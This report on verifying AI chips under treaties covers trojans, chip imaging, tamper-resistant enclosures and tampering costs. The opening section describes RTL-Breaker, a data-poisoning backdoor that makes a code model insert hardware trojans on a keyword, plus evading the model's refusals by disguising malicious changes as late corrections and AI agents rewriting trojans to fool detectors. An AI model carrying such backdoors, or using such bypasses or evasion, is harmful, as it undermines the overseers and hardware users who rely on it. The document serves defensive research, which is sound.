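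AI now helps write and check chip designs. Knechtel and colleagues describe RTL-Breaker, an attack that plants poisoned examples in public collections of chip-design code. A language model trained on these examples writes normal code unless a request contains a certain rare keyword, in which case it can add a trojan. A defence called SafeTune reduced the attack's success rate to 33%. Another defence reduced it to nearly zero by checking the model's code against only the functional part of the request, but this works only if the keyword is in the non-functional part.

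The model's refusals are not a dependable safeguard either. Knechtel and colleagues report that attackers can get past them by presenting a malicious change as a routine late correction to the design.

TrojanLoC, a language-model system for detecting trojans, scored 99% on a measure combining missed trojans and false alarms. In TrojanGYM, AI agents keep rewriting a trojan until a detector no longer recognises it, and they succeeded 83% of the time. The two results involve different kinds of detector, so TrojanGYM does not show that TrojanLoC would fail. But TrojanGYM is the more realistic test, because a state could keep rewriting its trojan for as long as it liked. An AI reviewer is a useful addition to a human audit, but its approval should not count as proof that a design is free of trojans.

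### Finding forty altered cells

Comparing a finished chip with its layout avoids some of these problems, because the inspector can treat any difference as suspicious without having to recognise malicious code. The most complete public test of this approach, *Red Team vs. Blue Team* by Puschner, Moos and colleagues, examined four chips made on 90, 65, 40 and 28 nm processes.

Moos had designed the chips for his doctoral research, so the group had both the chips and their layout files. They could not alter finished chips. Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* explains that Moos altered the files instead, and that colleagues who did not know where or how he had changed them had to find where the files and the chips differed.

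The file for each chip had ten changes. A digital chip consists mostly of standard cells, small ready-made circuits that each do a simple logical job, with filler cells in the gaps. In four places, the file showed filler where the chip had a logic cell, as if a foundry had added the logic cell. In the other six, the file named a different logic cell from the one on the chip. The 40 changes affected about 0.001% of the 3.4 million cells.

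The searchers ground and etched away the back of each chip until they reached the lowest layer of the circuit, which contains the cells. They took thousands of electron microscope pictures, stitched them together and lined them up with the layout file. Their software checked for added cells by looking for vias, the small vertical connections that logic cells have and filler cells lack. It checked for replaced cells by comparing each cell with another that had the same label.

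| Process | Cells checked | Added cells found | Replaced cells found | False alarms | Imaging time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 453,850 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 136 | about 34 hours |
| 65 nm | 571,060 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 6 | about 23 hours |
| 40 nm | 917,819 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 15 | about 53 hours |
| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 4 of 4 | 3 of 6 | 360 | about 36 hours |

In all, they found 37 of the 40 changes and raised 517 false alarms, about one for every 6,600 cells. The software took two to five hours per chip. A person could check a few hundred suspicious cells by eye, so the false alarms are a minor problem. Dust and debris caused 161 of the false alarms. On the 28 nm chip, a single speck or hair could hide a whole row of cells, and the group expected a clean room and a better microscope to improve the results.

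This result is encouraging for inspectors, but the pictures showed only the lowest layer, so an attacker who rerouted the wiring above it might have escaped notice. The changes were also in random positions and used cells that did not always look alike, whereas a real attacker would choose both more carefully.

### Cells that look the same and do the opposite

Dorschel and colleagues reused the same images to see how well a careful attacker could do. They compared every pair of cells that had the same width but different functions, and scored each pair by the share of vias that lined up, so a pair with 12 of 16 vias matching scored 0.75. A score of 1 meant their method could not tell the two cells apart.

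They found five such pairs in the 28 nm cell library, one each at 90 and 40 nm, and none at 65 nm. Nearly all the most similar cells were logical opposites, such as a buffer, which passes a signal on unchanged, and an inverter, which flips it. They call these pairs "invisible inversions".

To show the danger of swapped cells, Dorschel and colleagues designed trojans for Ibex, a small open-source processor core. Swapping three cells in the 65 nm version, or two in the 28 nm version, made the processor treat every program as fully privileged, with no change to the wiring. They checked the trojan layouts in simulation but never had them manufactured. The trojans were always on, so they would be discovered as soon as a program did something it should not have been allowed to do. A trojan that waited for a secret signal would need more swaps. Still, in a verification block, one swapped inverter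 in the right place might make the block accept a licence it should reject.

Their new method of comparing cells found all 24 replaced cells in the original experiment, including the three that Puschner and colleagues had missed. On the 28 nm chip, it cut false alarms for replaced cells from 343 to 91. On the 65 nm chip, however, it produced more than 5,000, compared with 6 for the older method, because it misclassified bright spots in the images as vias. Inspectors would therefore do best to use both methods.

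Neither method can distinguish cells that look identical, but designers can avoid using them. Dorschel and colleagues redesigned the 28 nm processor without the nine cell types in the five identical pairs. The chip's area grew by 0.013% and its power use by 0.022%. An attacker could still insert one of the excluded cells, but it would no longer match the cell the inspector expected. Because these increases are so small, a treaty's technical standard should require every verification block to avoid look-alike cells.

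Dorschel and colleagues predict that look-alike cells will become more common on newer processes, but their evidence is thin. Average similarity was about the same at 90, 65 and 40 nm and rose only at 28 nm, where they had a single library.

### From a test chip to an AI accelerator

An H100 is made on a process several generations newer than 28 nm and is much larger than these test chips. Imaging just under one square millimetre of the 28 nm chip took about 36 hours. An H100 has about 814 square millimetres of silicon, so one microscope working at the same speed would need roughly three and a half years to image one layer. The H100's smaller features would slow the imaging further.

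Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors divide up the work, either by grinding many copies of a chip down to different layers and imaging them all at once, or by using microscopes with many beams. This would require more money and more chips, but a treaty body could probably provide both.

Inspectors could also image only the verification block. One of Petrie's security blocks has about 10,000 logic gates. At the false-alarm rate of the 28 nm chip, a block that size would produce two or three false alarms, while a whole chip with a billion cells would produce about 245,000. But a trojan just outside the block could feed it false readings, so inspectors would also have to trace the meter's wires back to the circuits it measures.

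X-rays could in principle let inspectors check every chip and leave it working. Dorschel and colleagues write that the sharpest X-ray methods still require a synchrotron, a large particle accelerator, which rules them out for routine checks on thousands of chips. X-rays would also be poor at revealing dopant changes, and a high dose can damage transistors. For now they are better suited to finding extra parts on a board or inside a package.

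Infrared imaging also leaves the chip working. It cannot show individual cells on a modern process, but it might confirm that the large blocks are where they should be. Backside power wiring will prevent even this check on newer chips.

No imaging method is likely to catch a foundry that will do anything to cheat. Dorschel and colleagues say that no practical defence exists against an attacker with unlimited powers, so they study only attackers who swap cells. A host state with its own foundry could do more than swap cells.

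### What a sample says about the other chips

Inspectors can realistically destroy only a sample of the chips. They can still learn a lot about trojans in the masks from a small sample, because a mask prints the same pattern on every chip. If one chip has no such trojan, the others made from the same masks should have none either.

Inspectors have to know that the chips came from the same masks. A foundry could keep a second set for chips it expected nobody to examine. Masks for an advanced process cost many millions of dollars, which a state could easily pay. Inspectors should therefore draw their own chips at random from the finished stock and never accept samples picked by the manufacturer. Even then, a small sample would probably miss a doctored batch that made up only 1% of the stock.

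The result also applies only to the day of the sample. If the host state can replace chips afterwards, a clean sample from the factory is weak evidence of what is running in its data centres a year later. An open design helps with this, because it gives the state most of what it needs to manufacture a doctored copy of the block. The copy would lack the original's private key, but the state might extract that key with one of the methods described earlier. Inspectors can sample again in the data centres and fit seals and identifying marks that are hard to copy.

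Imaging a sample of chips can do a good deal to reassure a host state worried about its supplier, but considerably less to reassure inspectors worried about the host. The host can choose which chips to sample without telling anyone and keep the rest under guard. If China wanted to know whether the H20's circuits contained a backdoor, it could cut open some H20s and image them. A quick comparison would require Nvidia's layout files, and without them China would need a long reverse-engineering effort.

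### Dividing the work between factories

In split manufacture, no single factory makes or sees the whole system. Knechtel and colleagues describe a version for chips made of several chiplets mounted on an interposer, a base layer that carries the wiring between them. The foundries that make the chiplets never see that wiring, so they struggle to work out where a trojan would be useful.

The interposer can also contain its own circuits. A trusted factory could make it on an older process, and every message between chiplets would have to pass through it. Monitors in the interposer could then block forbidden messages. Knechtel and colleagues put the average performance loss at about 4%.

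A treaty would need a factory that both sides trust, which is hard to find. The US Department of Defense has a Trusted Foundry Program, but China would be unlikely to accept chips on the strength of that program. Older manufacturing processes help somewhat, because more countries can run them and observers from both sides could watch production. However, monitors that check only the traffic between chiplets would miss a trojan that makes a meter under-count within one chiplet.

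The two sides could instead each build a verification block to the same public specification and put both on every chip. Baker and colleagues similarly suggest that an inspecting side run the same computation on devices from different suppliers, so that a backdoor in one would make the results disagree. If the host state's block reported 9 × 10^25 operations and the other side's reported 9 × 10^26, inspectors would know that one of them was wrong and could remove the chip and image both blocks. The two blocks must take their readings separately, because a trojan on a shared wire would falsify both readings.

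Duplicate blocks work less well when they can also stop the chip. If either block can stop it alone, a trojan in the foreign block could shut down the host state's data centres. If stopping it requires both blocks, the host state can use its own block to prevent a shutdown, so the limit can't be enforced.

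## Enclosures that resist, record or respond to tampering

Probes, interposers and glitching equipment all need physical access to a chip or its wiring, so an obvious defence is to seal the hardware in a box. A strong box only slows an attacker down. To do more, the enclosure has to detect a break-in and then leave a trace for an inspector, erase the chip's keys or destroy the chip. An enclosure would do nothing about a trojan that was already inside, and little about attacks that use only software.

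### Sensing a break-in

Banks have long used such enclosures for hardware security modules (HSMs), small computers that hold cryptographic keys. In early models, a switch cut the power to the key memory when someone opened the lid. According to *Tamper Resistance*, attackers could cut through the casing instead. Manufacturers added light sensors and tilt switches, but a dishonest maintenance engineer could disable those on one visit and take the keys on the next. The better products then surrounded the electronics with a continuous sensor, so an attacker coming from any direction would have to break through it.

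| What the enclosure measures | Needs a battery when unplugged? | Reaction time | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resistance or capacitance of a mesh | Yes | Milliseconds | A careful attacker may expose the wires and bypass them |
| A key derived from the cover (PUF) | No | None while off; seconds to recreate the key at start-up | Error correction can hide small amounts of damage |
| Radio waves inside the case | Yes | Up to several seconds in prototypes | Blind spots, and noise from fans and heat |
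| Light, temperature, voltage or radiation | Yes | Milliseconds for electronic sensing, longer for slow changes such as cooling | Each sensor covers few attacks, and normal conditions can set it off |

### Conductive meshes

An enclosure's mesh works like the sensor wires on smartcard chips, but it covers the whole box. A circuit measures the wires' electrical resistance, which changes if a drill cuts a wire or connects two. With other meshes, the circuit measures capacitance, the ability of neighbouring conductors to store charge, which changes when someone removes some of the metal.

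An attacker usually tries to make a hole without breaking the circuit. IBM's µABYSS, built in the mid-1980s, had loops of fine nichrome wire set in epoxy. Slow sandblasting could expose such wires intact, allowing an attacker to connect a bypass around them. In 2018 the hardware security researcher Sergei Skorobogatov used acid and masking to reach a live, battery-powered chip under wires in epoxy. The chip was in a Vasco Digipass 270, a small device that generates login codes.

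IBM's later 4758 coprocessor, an HSM on a plug-in card, had four overlapping zigzag conductors inside a urethane sheet. IBM embedded the sheet in a chemically similar material, so an attacker cutting inwards would struggle even to find the conductors.

A mesh works only while something is measuring it, so the device needs a battery whenever it is unplugged. Obermaier and Immler (2018), in *The Past, Present, and Future of Physical Security Enclosures*, argue that batteries add weight, limit storage time and complicate shipping. A battery also supplies little power, which makes sensitive measurements difficult. An AI chip in a data centre has plenty of power, so its battery would matter mainly during shipping, storage and outages. But if the battery ran out, the enclosure would have no record of what happened afterwards, and the inspecting side would have to treat the chip as compromised.

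### Covers that supply the key

An enclosure does not need a battery if its mesh serves as a physical unclonable function (PUF). At start-up, the device measures variations in the mesh, rather than in the chip, and derives from them the key that decrypts its other secrets. Drilling through the mesh while the device is off changes these measurements, so the device derives a different key and cannot decrypt the secrets.

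*The Wiretap Channel for Capacitive PUF-Based Security Enclosures* (Garb, Xhemrishi and colleagues, 2022) describes an envelope of this kind that wraps around a circuit board. It is about 0.3 mm thick and has two layers of 16 copper electrodes, which are 0.1 mm wide and 0.1 mm apart. The system takes about 50 milliseconds to measure 128 differences between the capacitances where the electrodes cross. A 0.3 mm drill destroys two electrodes.

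Temperature also changes the measurements. Garb and colleagues analysed data from 115 covers of a related design. The variations that make up the key had a standard deviation of 30 femtofarads (a unit of capacitance), and the measurement noise was 1.7 femtofarads. But warming a cover from 20 °C to 60 °C shifted some readings by up to about 20 femtofarads. The device therefore needs error correction to recover the same key when it is warm, and that correction could also cancel out the changes that drilling makes to the readings.

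One solution is a code that corrects ordinary errors but leaves an attacker who drills through the enclosure with too little information to work out the key. In simulations, the attacker still faced 100 bits of uncertainty, or about 10^30 possible keys, which is ample if the simulations model the damage correctly. An AI chip's enclosure would have to tolerate larger temperature changes than a bank's key store does, and wider tolerances make tampering easier.

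Protective enclosures have become easier to manufacture. Many older ones required specialised equipment, but *Secure Physical Enclosures from Covers with Tamper-Resistance* presents a batteryless cover made from standard flexible circuit boards.

Petrie and Aarne warn that recreating the key might take seconds, too slow to stop some attacks in progress. As with a PUF inside a chip, an attacker could also try to read the key while the device is using it. O'Gara and colleagues suggest the enclosure could switch to live monitoring after it has produced the key. This combination looks best for an AI chip, which has power to spare when it is running and could be shipped without a battery.

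### Filling the case with radio waves

A mesh has to cover every surface, which is awkward for a whole server. In *Anti-Tamper Radio*, Staat, Tobisch and colleagues (2021) instead placed two antennas inside a metal case. Radio waves from one antenna reflect off the interior and reach the other by many paths, producing a pattern that depends on everything in the case. The system records this pattern at the start and raises an alarm if later readings differ too much.

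A robot tested the system by pushing needles through small holes in the lid. In an empty box, the system detected needles 0.1 mm thick at a depth of 16 mm. A ten-day test in a working server used 1 mm needles inserted 40 mm deep. Each sweep of the radio frequencies took about 250 milliseconds, and the prototype averaged ten sweeps, so a full reading took about 2.5 seconds. A cheaper version, built from transceivers costing less than $5 each, took 700 milliseconds per sweep.

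Detecting a needle was much harder in the server than in the empty box. Only 117 of the 170 holes through which a needle could enter were in the area that the antennas covered well. Staat and colleagues also expected the underside of the main circuit board to be poorly protected. Fans and changes in processor load altered the signal even when nobody touched the server. Discarding the noisiest 30% of frequencies helped a lot, but at some moments the system still could not tell a needle from normal operation.

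Earlier work on anti-tamper radio also assumed that an attacker could not predict how an intrusion would change the signal. A host state with thousands of identical servers could build a copy and practise on it. *Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection* (Shaygan Tabar, Elders-Boll and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with a board of 64 small reflectors inside the case. Each reflector has two settings, so there are 2^64 possible combinations. If the system picks one at random, an attacker who knows the case perfectly still doesn't know which signal to imitate.

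The same board might let the system use a much narrower band of frequencies, which would reduce interference and regulatory problems. Shaygan Tabar and colleagues tested 250 positions in a desktop computer, and with the original 7 gigahertz of bandwidth, the system detected a 0.3 mm needle at all of them. With 20 megahertz, it missed the needle at 77% of the positions. With random reflector settings at the same frequency, it missed between 36% and 70%. The group also found a way to choose better settings without knowing where the attacker would strike. But a system that uses only its most sensitive settings is easier to predict, so it loses some of the protection that randomness provides.

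Petrie and Aarne note that the original tests used only metal probes. Plastic or glass tools would probably disturb the radio waves less. Radio sensing is therefore too immature to replace a mesh, but it is promising as a second layer around one.

### Cold, light and radiation

Other sensors protect against attempts to defeat the alarm itself. One of the best-known methods is to cool the device. *Tamper Resistance* explains that below about −20 °C, a common type of memory keeps its contents for several seconds after losing power, and for minutes at the temperature of liquid nitrogen. An attacker could freeze the device, cut the power, break in and read the keys before they faded. A temperature sensor lets the device overwrite its keys before it gets that cold.

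Radiation can also burn data into memory, as can storing the same data for a long time. After one security module had held the same master keys for some years, about 90% of the relevant bits reappeared at power-up. A verification block might keep a key for just as long, so it should regularly move or invert the stored copy.

These sensors can cause trouble during ordinary shipping, because an aircraft hold may be as cold as −40 °C. Anderson reports buying security modules on eBay that were dead on arrival. An AI chip that destroyed itself in the cold would need heated transport or a less sensitive setting for the journey. The less sensitive setting would give a thief or a host state an opportunity to tamper with the chip.

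Petrie and Aarne suggest spreading many sensors around the enclosure and letting each one trigger the response, so that an attacker cannot disable them all at one point. However, ten independent sensors would produce about ten times as many false alarms as one. Requiring two sensors to agree would reduce false alarms, but an attacker could then succeed by staying out of range of all but one.

### Erasing a key or destroying a chip

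When an enclosure detects a break-in, the easiest response is to erase the secret keys. This is enough if the treaty is only meant to reveal cheating, but a state that has openly quit the treaty may still be able to compute with the chips.

A designer could try to make the chip useless without its key by encrypting something it needs, such as its firmware or the settings tuned for that chip. Petrie and Aarne doubt that this would stop a sophisticated attacker, because one employee of the manufacturer could unlock every chip by leaking the firmware. Tuned settings are harder to leak in bulk, but a state could try to work them out again. To enforce a future limit reliably, the response to tampering has to destroy the chip's ability to function.

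Petrie and Aarne describe three ways to disable a chip when tampering is detected. The simplest is to charge large capacitors during normal operation, then discharge them into critical parts of the chip, producing a surge the circuits can't tolerate. This needs only simple extra circuitry and no change to the main chip, so it suits existing hardware. But somebody would have to test whether the surge reliably ruins the parts that do the computing, not just a replaceable power component beside them.

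Antifuses, the one-time memory cells that the RP2350 uses to store keys, would do more thorough damage. A designer could scatter thousands or millions of them through an AI chip and make the chip work only while they hold a certain pattern. The tamper response would permanently change that pattern, disabling the chip. Antifuses are a proven technology, but the designer would have to build them in from the start, which rules out chips already in use. Changing them also takes a high voltage, and if that came from outside the enclosure, an attacker could cut the supply before tampering.

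The most experimental option is nanothermite, a material that burns extremely hot when ignited by a small electrical pulse. A layer on the chip's surface could melt critical components. In principle, a manufacturer could apply it to a finished chip, but it would cover the surface through which the chip loses heat. Some military devices already use a related method on a smaller scale, sealing memory chips in steel cans beside a thermite charge just large enough to destroy them.

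*Thwarting Key Extraction and Supply Chain attacks by Detonating GPUs*, a 2025 talk at BSides Las Vegas, reports eight tests on the Nvidia P100, an older data-centre chip, mostly using commercial detonators that cost about $9 each. Four tests clearly destroyed the chip, one knocked it off its board, and the other three left it intact or had no clear effect. According to the talk's summary, the method is reliable when the charge is in the right position. The results fit that claim, but eight tests in several different arrangements cannot establish a failure rate.

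The tests also did not connect the charges to a tamper sensor. Licensed specialists ran the tests with permits, and a commercial version would need approval for shipping, storage and disposal, as well as a container that protects people nearby. Few data-centre operators seem likely to accept 100,000 small explosive charges. Capacitors are a better starting point for existing chips, and antifuses for new ones.

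All of these responses need energy at the moment of attack. A PUF cover with no battery cannot destroy anything while unplugged, so an attacker who opened it then would lose the keys but keep the chip. A battery-free cover therefore works well for verifying past use but poorly for enforcing future limits.

A destructive response would also worry the host state, because it is effectively a kill switch. Petrie and colleagues propose keeping the detection and response circuits separate from the guarantee processor, so that no remote message could trigger them. This rule is sensible, and auditors could check that the design follows it. It would not stop someone in the building from destroying the chip simply by damaging the enclosure.

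### The record of IBM's coprocessors

The IBM 4758 was the leading commercial security module of the early 2000s. Anderson and his students spent much of 2000 to 2005 trying to break it and never found a way to attack its hardware.

A programmer with access to the bank's computer could make the card leak keys or customers' PINs by sending it a series of commands. Many of the flaws that allowed this existed because the card had to remain compatible with older equipment. Petrie and Aarne mention that an older IBM coprocessor has been broken. The attack they cite extracted a key from a 4758 in this way, so it is evidence about the card's software rather than its enclosure.

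Later IBM models kept much of the same design. Staat and colleagues report that the 4767 has a mesh, voltage sensors and temperature sensors. As of April 2025, Petrie and Aarne had found no publicly known break of the enclosures on the best-certified devices from IBM and Private Machines. Other manufacturers' modules have also failed through their software. In 2019, two researchers exploited a programming error in a Gemalto module to install their own firmware, which could download all the module's secrets.

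This is a good record, but it comes mostly from companies and universities with limited budgets. Manufacturers also reveal little about how their enclosures work, which makes independent testing harder, and a government that had broken one would have good reason to keep it secret. So the record does not contradict Petrie and Aarne's view that states can probably defeat even these enclosures, at an unknown cost per device. That view is a judgement, because no public test has involved a state's resources. Treaty designers should still adopt it, because if they wrongly assumed that an enclosure could withstand a state, they would find out only after relying on it.

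### Seals that experts can open

A tamper-evident enclosure can be much simpler than one that responds to tampering. The most basic kind is a locked box with a seal that should break or change visibly when someone opens it. Nuclear inspectors have relied on seals and cameras for decades, and Petrie and Aarne suggest adapting both to data centres.

In 1997, Roger Johnston and Anthony Garcia of Los Alamos National Laboratory reported that they had learned to defeat all 94 kinds of security seal they studied, using fast, cheap, low-tech methods. Some of the seals were electronic, and many were in use for critical purposes. A seal's price was a poor guide to its security. However, Johnston and Garcia thought that small changes to many of the seals, or to how people used them, would make them much better.

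Like Johnston and Garcia, a host state would have identical seals to practise on and as much time as it wanted. An ordinary seal on each server would therefore be weak evidence on its own. Petrie and Aarne reply that it would still be difficult to open a large share of a data centre's machines unnoticed, especially with several kinds of seal and continuous video. This is plausible as long as inspectors, not the host state, control the cameras and recordings.

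An enclosure with measurable electrical properties is better than a seal that inspectors check by eye. Inspectors could record the capacitances of a PUF cover before delivery, then request a new measurement later and compare the two. An attacker would then have to reproduce the cover's electrical details as well as its appearance.

### Getting 1,200 watts out of a sealed box

Security modules run cool enough to sit under a solid layer of plastic. Nvidia's B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat, and Nvidia lists a maximum of 1,400 watts for its successor, the B300. An enclosure for these chips has to let that heat escape without giving an attacker access to the hardware.

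One option is to place the barrier between the chip and its cooler. The temperature difference across a layer equals the heat flow times the thickness, divided by the area times the material's thermal conductivity. If a B200's 1,200 watts had to cross 0.1 mm of ordinary plastic film over about 16 square centimetres of silicon, with a typical conductivity of 0.2 watts per metre per degree, the difference would be 1,200 × 0.0001 / (0.0016 × 0.2), or 375 °C. The chip would fail long before that, so the plastic envelope that Garb and colleagues describe could not go there. A ceramic such as aluminium nitride conducts heat several hundred times better and would add less than 1 °C, but the manufacturer would have to build the sensing wires into it.

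The other option is to put the cooler inside the enclosure. With air cooling, the walls need openings. Petrie and Aarne suggest filling these with metal-coated foam, which would let air through but leave no straight path for a tool. They also suggest using radio waves to detect changes in the foam. With liquid cooling, pipes could pass through the wall with a similar filter inside them. Alternatively, a closed loop of liquid inside the enclosure could carry heat to a metal exchanger in the wall, and a second loop would carry it away from there.

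The closed cooling loop looks safest because nothing flows between the inside and the outside, but it puts a pump, joints and coolant in a box that nobody is supposed to open. All of these designs still need power and network cables to pass through the wall.

### Sealing a chip, a tray or a rack

Enclosing a single chip leaves the attacker the least surface to search for flaws, and a manufacturer could add the enclosure early in the supply chain. But each new chip would need its own enclosure design. A rack-sized enclosure could follow standard dimensions and fit around existing equipment, so developers could have it ready sooner. However, one successful break-in would expose every chip inside, such as all 72 in Nvidia's NVL72 system.

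Repairs make large enclosures even less attractive. In 2024 Meta reported 466 interruptions in 54 days of training its largest Llama 3 model on 16,000 H100s. It attributed 78% of the unexpected interruptions to confirmed hardware problems. That is at most about 360 hardware faults in roughly 2,370 chip-years, or about 0.15 per chip per year.

At that rate, a sealed rack of 72 chips would have about 11 faults a year, or one every five weeks. A tray of four would have one every 20 months, and a single chip one every six or seven years. Enclosures would need opening less often than this, because a restart fixes some faults and others affect cables or network equipment outside the enclosure. Newer chips may also fail at different rates. But even if only one fault in ten required opening the enclosure, a rack would be opened about once a year.

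Operators could include spare chips and leave the broken ones in place. Eight spares in a rack would last about nine months if every fault disabled a chip, or about seven years if one in ten did. Petrie and Aarne note that this is easier in the NVL72, where all the chips connect through central switches, than in Google's systems, where each chip connects to its neighbours and a broken one disrupts the network. Designers can also put parts that wear out, such as batteries and fans, outside the sealed core, as the better HSM makers do.

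Every legitimate repair is also an opportunity to tamper. A mesh generally cannot be resealed after someone cuts it, so the repaired machine would need a new one. A radio system can record a new reference pattern once the case is closed, which is convenient for a company that trusts its technicians. Under a treaty, however, the host state could install a probe during a repair and then record the altered interior as normal, so the inspecting side would have to control this step.

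The sealed boundary could be as large as a room or a whole building. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a proposed standard for protecting valuable AI models, calls for shielded racks, secure rooms and double-door entrances that let in one person at a time. These measures keep outsiders away from the hardware, but a host state would be running the building. The measures would therefore help the inspecting side only if that side's own staff or sensors also monitored the entrances.

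*Remote inspection of adversary-controlled environments* reports a test of a system that monitors a room remotely. The system sends radio waves through a room with adjustable mirrors and can detect changes of a few millimetres. It is meant for stored nuclear weapons and does not require tamper-resistant sensors at the site. It could suit AI chips that a treaty had placed in storage, but it would be much harder to use in a working data centre, where fans spin and technicians visit.

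### A hundred false alarms a year

Even if each enclosure averaged only one false alarm per 1,000 years of operation, which would be very good for a device with several sensitive sensors, a country with 100,000 enclosures would have about 100 false alarms a year, or roughly two a week.

If each enclosure held one chip and destroyed it when the alarm went off, the country would lose 0.1% of its chips a year to false alarms. That loss would be financially tolerable and far smaller than the country might suffer from ordinary faults. Larger enclosures with the same false-alarm rate would destroy the same number of chips on average. For example, 100,000 chips in racks of 72 would need about 1,390 enclosures, which would give 1.4 false alarms a year and destroy about 100 chips. But a rack would probably have a higher false-alarm rate, because it has more surface, sensors and moving parts than a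 single chip.

A greater danger is that a single cause, such as a cooling failure, an earthquake or a flaw in one batch of sensors, could set off thousands of enclosures on the same day. A state that depends on its AI chips would then face a national emergency, and it might suspect the other side of sabotage. Designers could reduce this risk by setting the alarm threshold higher, but the enclosures would then miss more attacks.

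A false alarm is much easier to recover from if it only erases a key, because inspectors could examine the chip, install a new key and return the chip to service. They would still have to tell a false alarm from a failed attack, and a host state would naturally claim that the sensor had malfunctioned.

### How close is a working enclosure?

No public design that combines these parts around a modern AI chip has withstood testing by skilled attackers. In *flexHEG*, Davidad proposes surrounding the chip with sensors for every kind of intrusion and sources of ultrasonic and electromagnetic noise to hide any signals that leak out. Fuses buried between layers of PUFs would disable the chip. Davidad thinks this is physically possible but acknowledges that some of the necessary parts remain unsolved problems.

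*Can Hardware Save Us from Software?*, a forecasting article, reports that flexHEG projects received about $4 million in November 2024 and that an early prototype was successfully demonstrated the same month. It adds that work has since stalled, with no flexHEG project active, because this kind of security is expensive to develop and may earn little revenue. Two start-ups are developing related products. Tamper Sec is working on physical protection that operators can add to existing servers, and Earendil on hardware that destroys itself when someone tampers with it. The article found little public information about how secure either product is.

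In January 2024 Aarne, Fist and Withers estimated that fully tamper-proof hardware would take four to eight years to develop. The article subtracts about a year for progress since then and adds three to five years to replace the chips in major data centres. Counting from early 2026, it estimates that this hardware would be widely deployed between 2032 and 2037, and that tamper-evident hardware could be added to existing machines between 2029 and 2033. Both ranges assume generous funding and help from chipmakers, neither of which has appeared. The article also notes that AI could speed up the work.

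The earlier range is easier to believe. Petrie and Aarne think that adapting existing tamper-evidence methods to AI servers would take only 2 to 10 person-years, ideally including attempts by outside experts to defeat the result. Meshes, PUF covers and cameras already exist, so most of that effort would go into cooling, repairs and testing. The later range depends on whether any enclosure can stop a state that attacks openly, and more development time may not achieve that.

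## Tampering with thousands of chips: cost and the odds of being caught

Nearly all the attacks described so far targeted only one chip or a few. Whether a state could use them to cheat on a treaty depends on how many chips it would have to tamper with. Petrie and Aarne note that stealing sensitive data might take a single compromised device, while escaping a licensing limit might take thousands or millions. Their companion volume on treaties, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025), adds that a few chips would be enough to break some rules about how a finished model is fine-tuned or used.

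Hiding a large training run takes far more tampering. A run of 10^26 operations would take one H100 about 1,600 years at full speed, but real training is slower. At 40% of full speed, it needs about 4,000 chip-years, or 16,000 chips for three months. To hide the whole run, the host state would have to corrupt the meters on all 16,000 chips.

### What each tampered chip costs

The total cost of attacking n chips is roughly F + nc. F is the cost of developing the attack, including specialists, equipment and the chips ruined during development, and c is the cost of applying the finished attack to each chip. The average cost per chip is therefore F/n + c, which falls as n grows but never drops below c.

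As an invented example, let the fixed cost F be $100 million and the cost per chip c be $5,000, which would pay for about a day on a university's ion-beam tool at $200 an hour. Tampering with 10,000 chips would cost $150 million, or $15,000 each. Tampering with 100,000 would cost $600 million, or $6,000 each.

AI chips cost much more than that. In July 2025, traders in China were asking over 3 million yuan for a server with eight Nvidia B200s, or about $52,000 per chip including its share of the server, according to BNN Bloomberg's *In China, repair demand for banned Nvidia AI chipsets booms* (2025). Prices have risen since. By June 2026, black-market Blackwell systems had reached $1.1 million, about double their original cost, according to Mujtaba's *China Fails To Stop Tech Firms From Using NVIDIA Chips* (2026). If those were standard eight-chip servers, each chip cost about $137,000. In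 November, Downing's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (2026) put a B300 rack at $2.8 million, which is at least $39,000 per chip even if the rack held 72.

On these figures, tampering would add between 12% and 29% to the price of a $52,000 chip. That would do little to deter a state willing to break a treaty for secret computing power.

Ruined chips can greatly increase the cost of tampering. If a share s of attempts leaves a working chip, the attacker makes 1/s attempts on average for every usable chip. With V as the price of a chip, the cost per usable chip, leaving out F, is (c + (1 − s)V)/s. With V at $50,000 and c still at $5,000, that cost is about $11,000 at a 90% success rate, $60,000 at 50%, and $500,000 at 10%. A designer can therefore make tampering much more expensive by making each attempt more likely to ruin the chip, even if attempts take no longer.

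Petrie's off-switches are meant to stop a secret $1 billion project from using 10,000 or more chips without permission. If developing the attack cost $100 million, the project would have $90,000 left for each of 10,000 chips, so the design would have to keep the cost per usable chip above $90,000. A state could spend more than $1 billion, but if it can buy a smuggled chip with no verification block for $52,000 or even $137,000, it has no reason to pay more than that to tamper with a declared one. Extra tamper protection beyond that price is wasted unless smuggling also becomes harder.

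### Class breaks and per-chip attacks

In a class break, the fixed cost F may be enormous, but the cost per chip c is close to zero. In other attacks, c stays high no matter how many chips the attacker has already tampered with. The table sorts the main attacks from earlier sections.

| Attack | Work done once | Work on each further chip | Effect of giving every chip its own key |
|---|---|---|---|
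| Editing the circuit | Map the circuit and practise | Hours or more on an ion-beam tool, with some chips ruined | None |
| Reading a key by destroying the chip | Find the key memory | None if chips share the key | The stolen key no longer helps hide other chips' work |
| Reading a key and leaving the chip working | Find the key memory | None if chips share the key | The attacker must repeat the reading on every chip |
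| Glitching the start-up check | Find the right pulse | Fit a cheap implant | Little, because the attacker's firmware can use the chip's own key |
| Exploiting a firmware flaw | Find the flaw | Run a program | Little, for the same reason |
| Planting a trojan in the masks | Corrupt the design or the foundry | None | Little, if the trojan falsifies the meter |

Giving each chip its own key forces an attacker to extract keys one chip at a time, but this is a real obstacle only if each extraction is expensive. Lohrke and colleagues' laser attack on an FPGA cost $2,100 to develop and about $75 per key. At those prices, attacking 10,000 chips that share one key would cost under $2,200. If each chip had a different key, the attack would cost about $752,000, and a single machine taking 15 minutes per key would need 2,500 hours, or about 15 weeks. That is roughly 350 times as expensive, but still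 trivial for a state. Keys would be much harder to read from an AI chip with better-protected key memory.

A flaw in updatable firmware may expose every chip that runs it only until the next compulsory update. Petrie and Aarne also note that a company caught exploiting a firmware flaw could plausibly deny having meant to. A state could not plausibly deny intent if its chips were found to have been edited with an ion beam.

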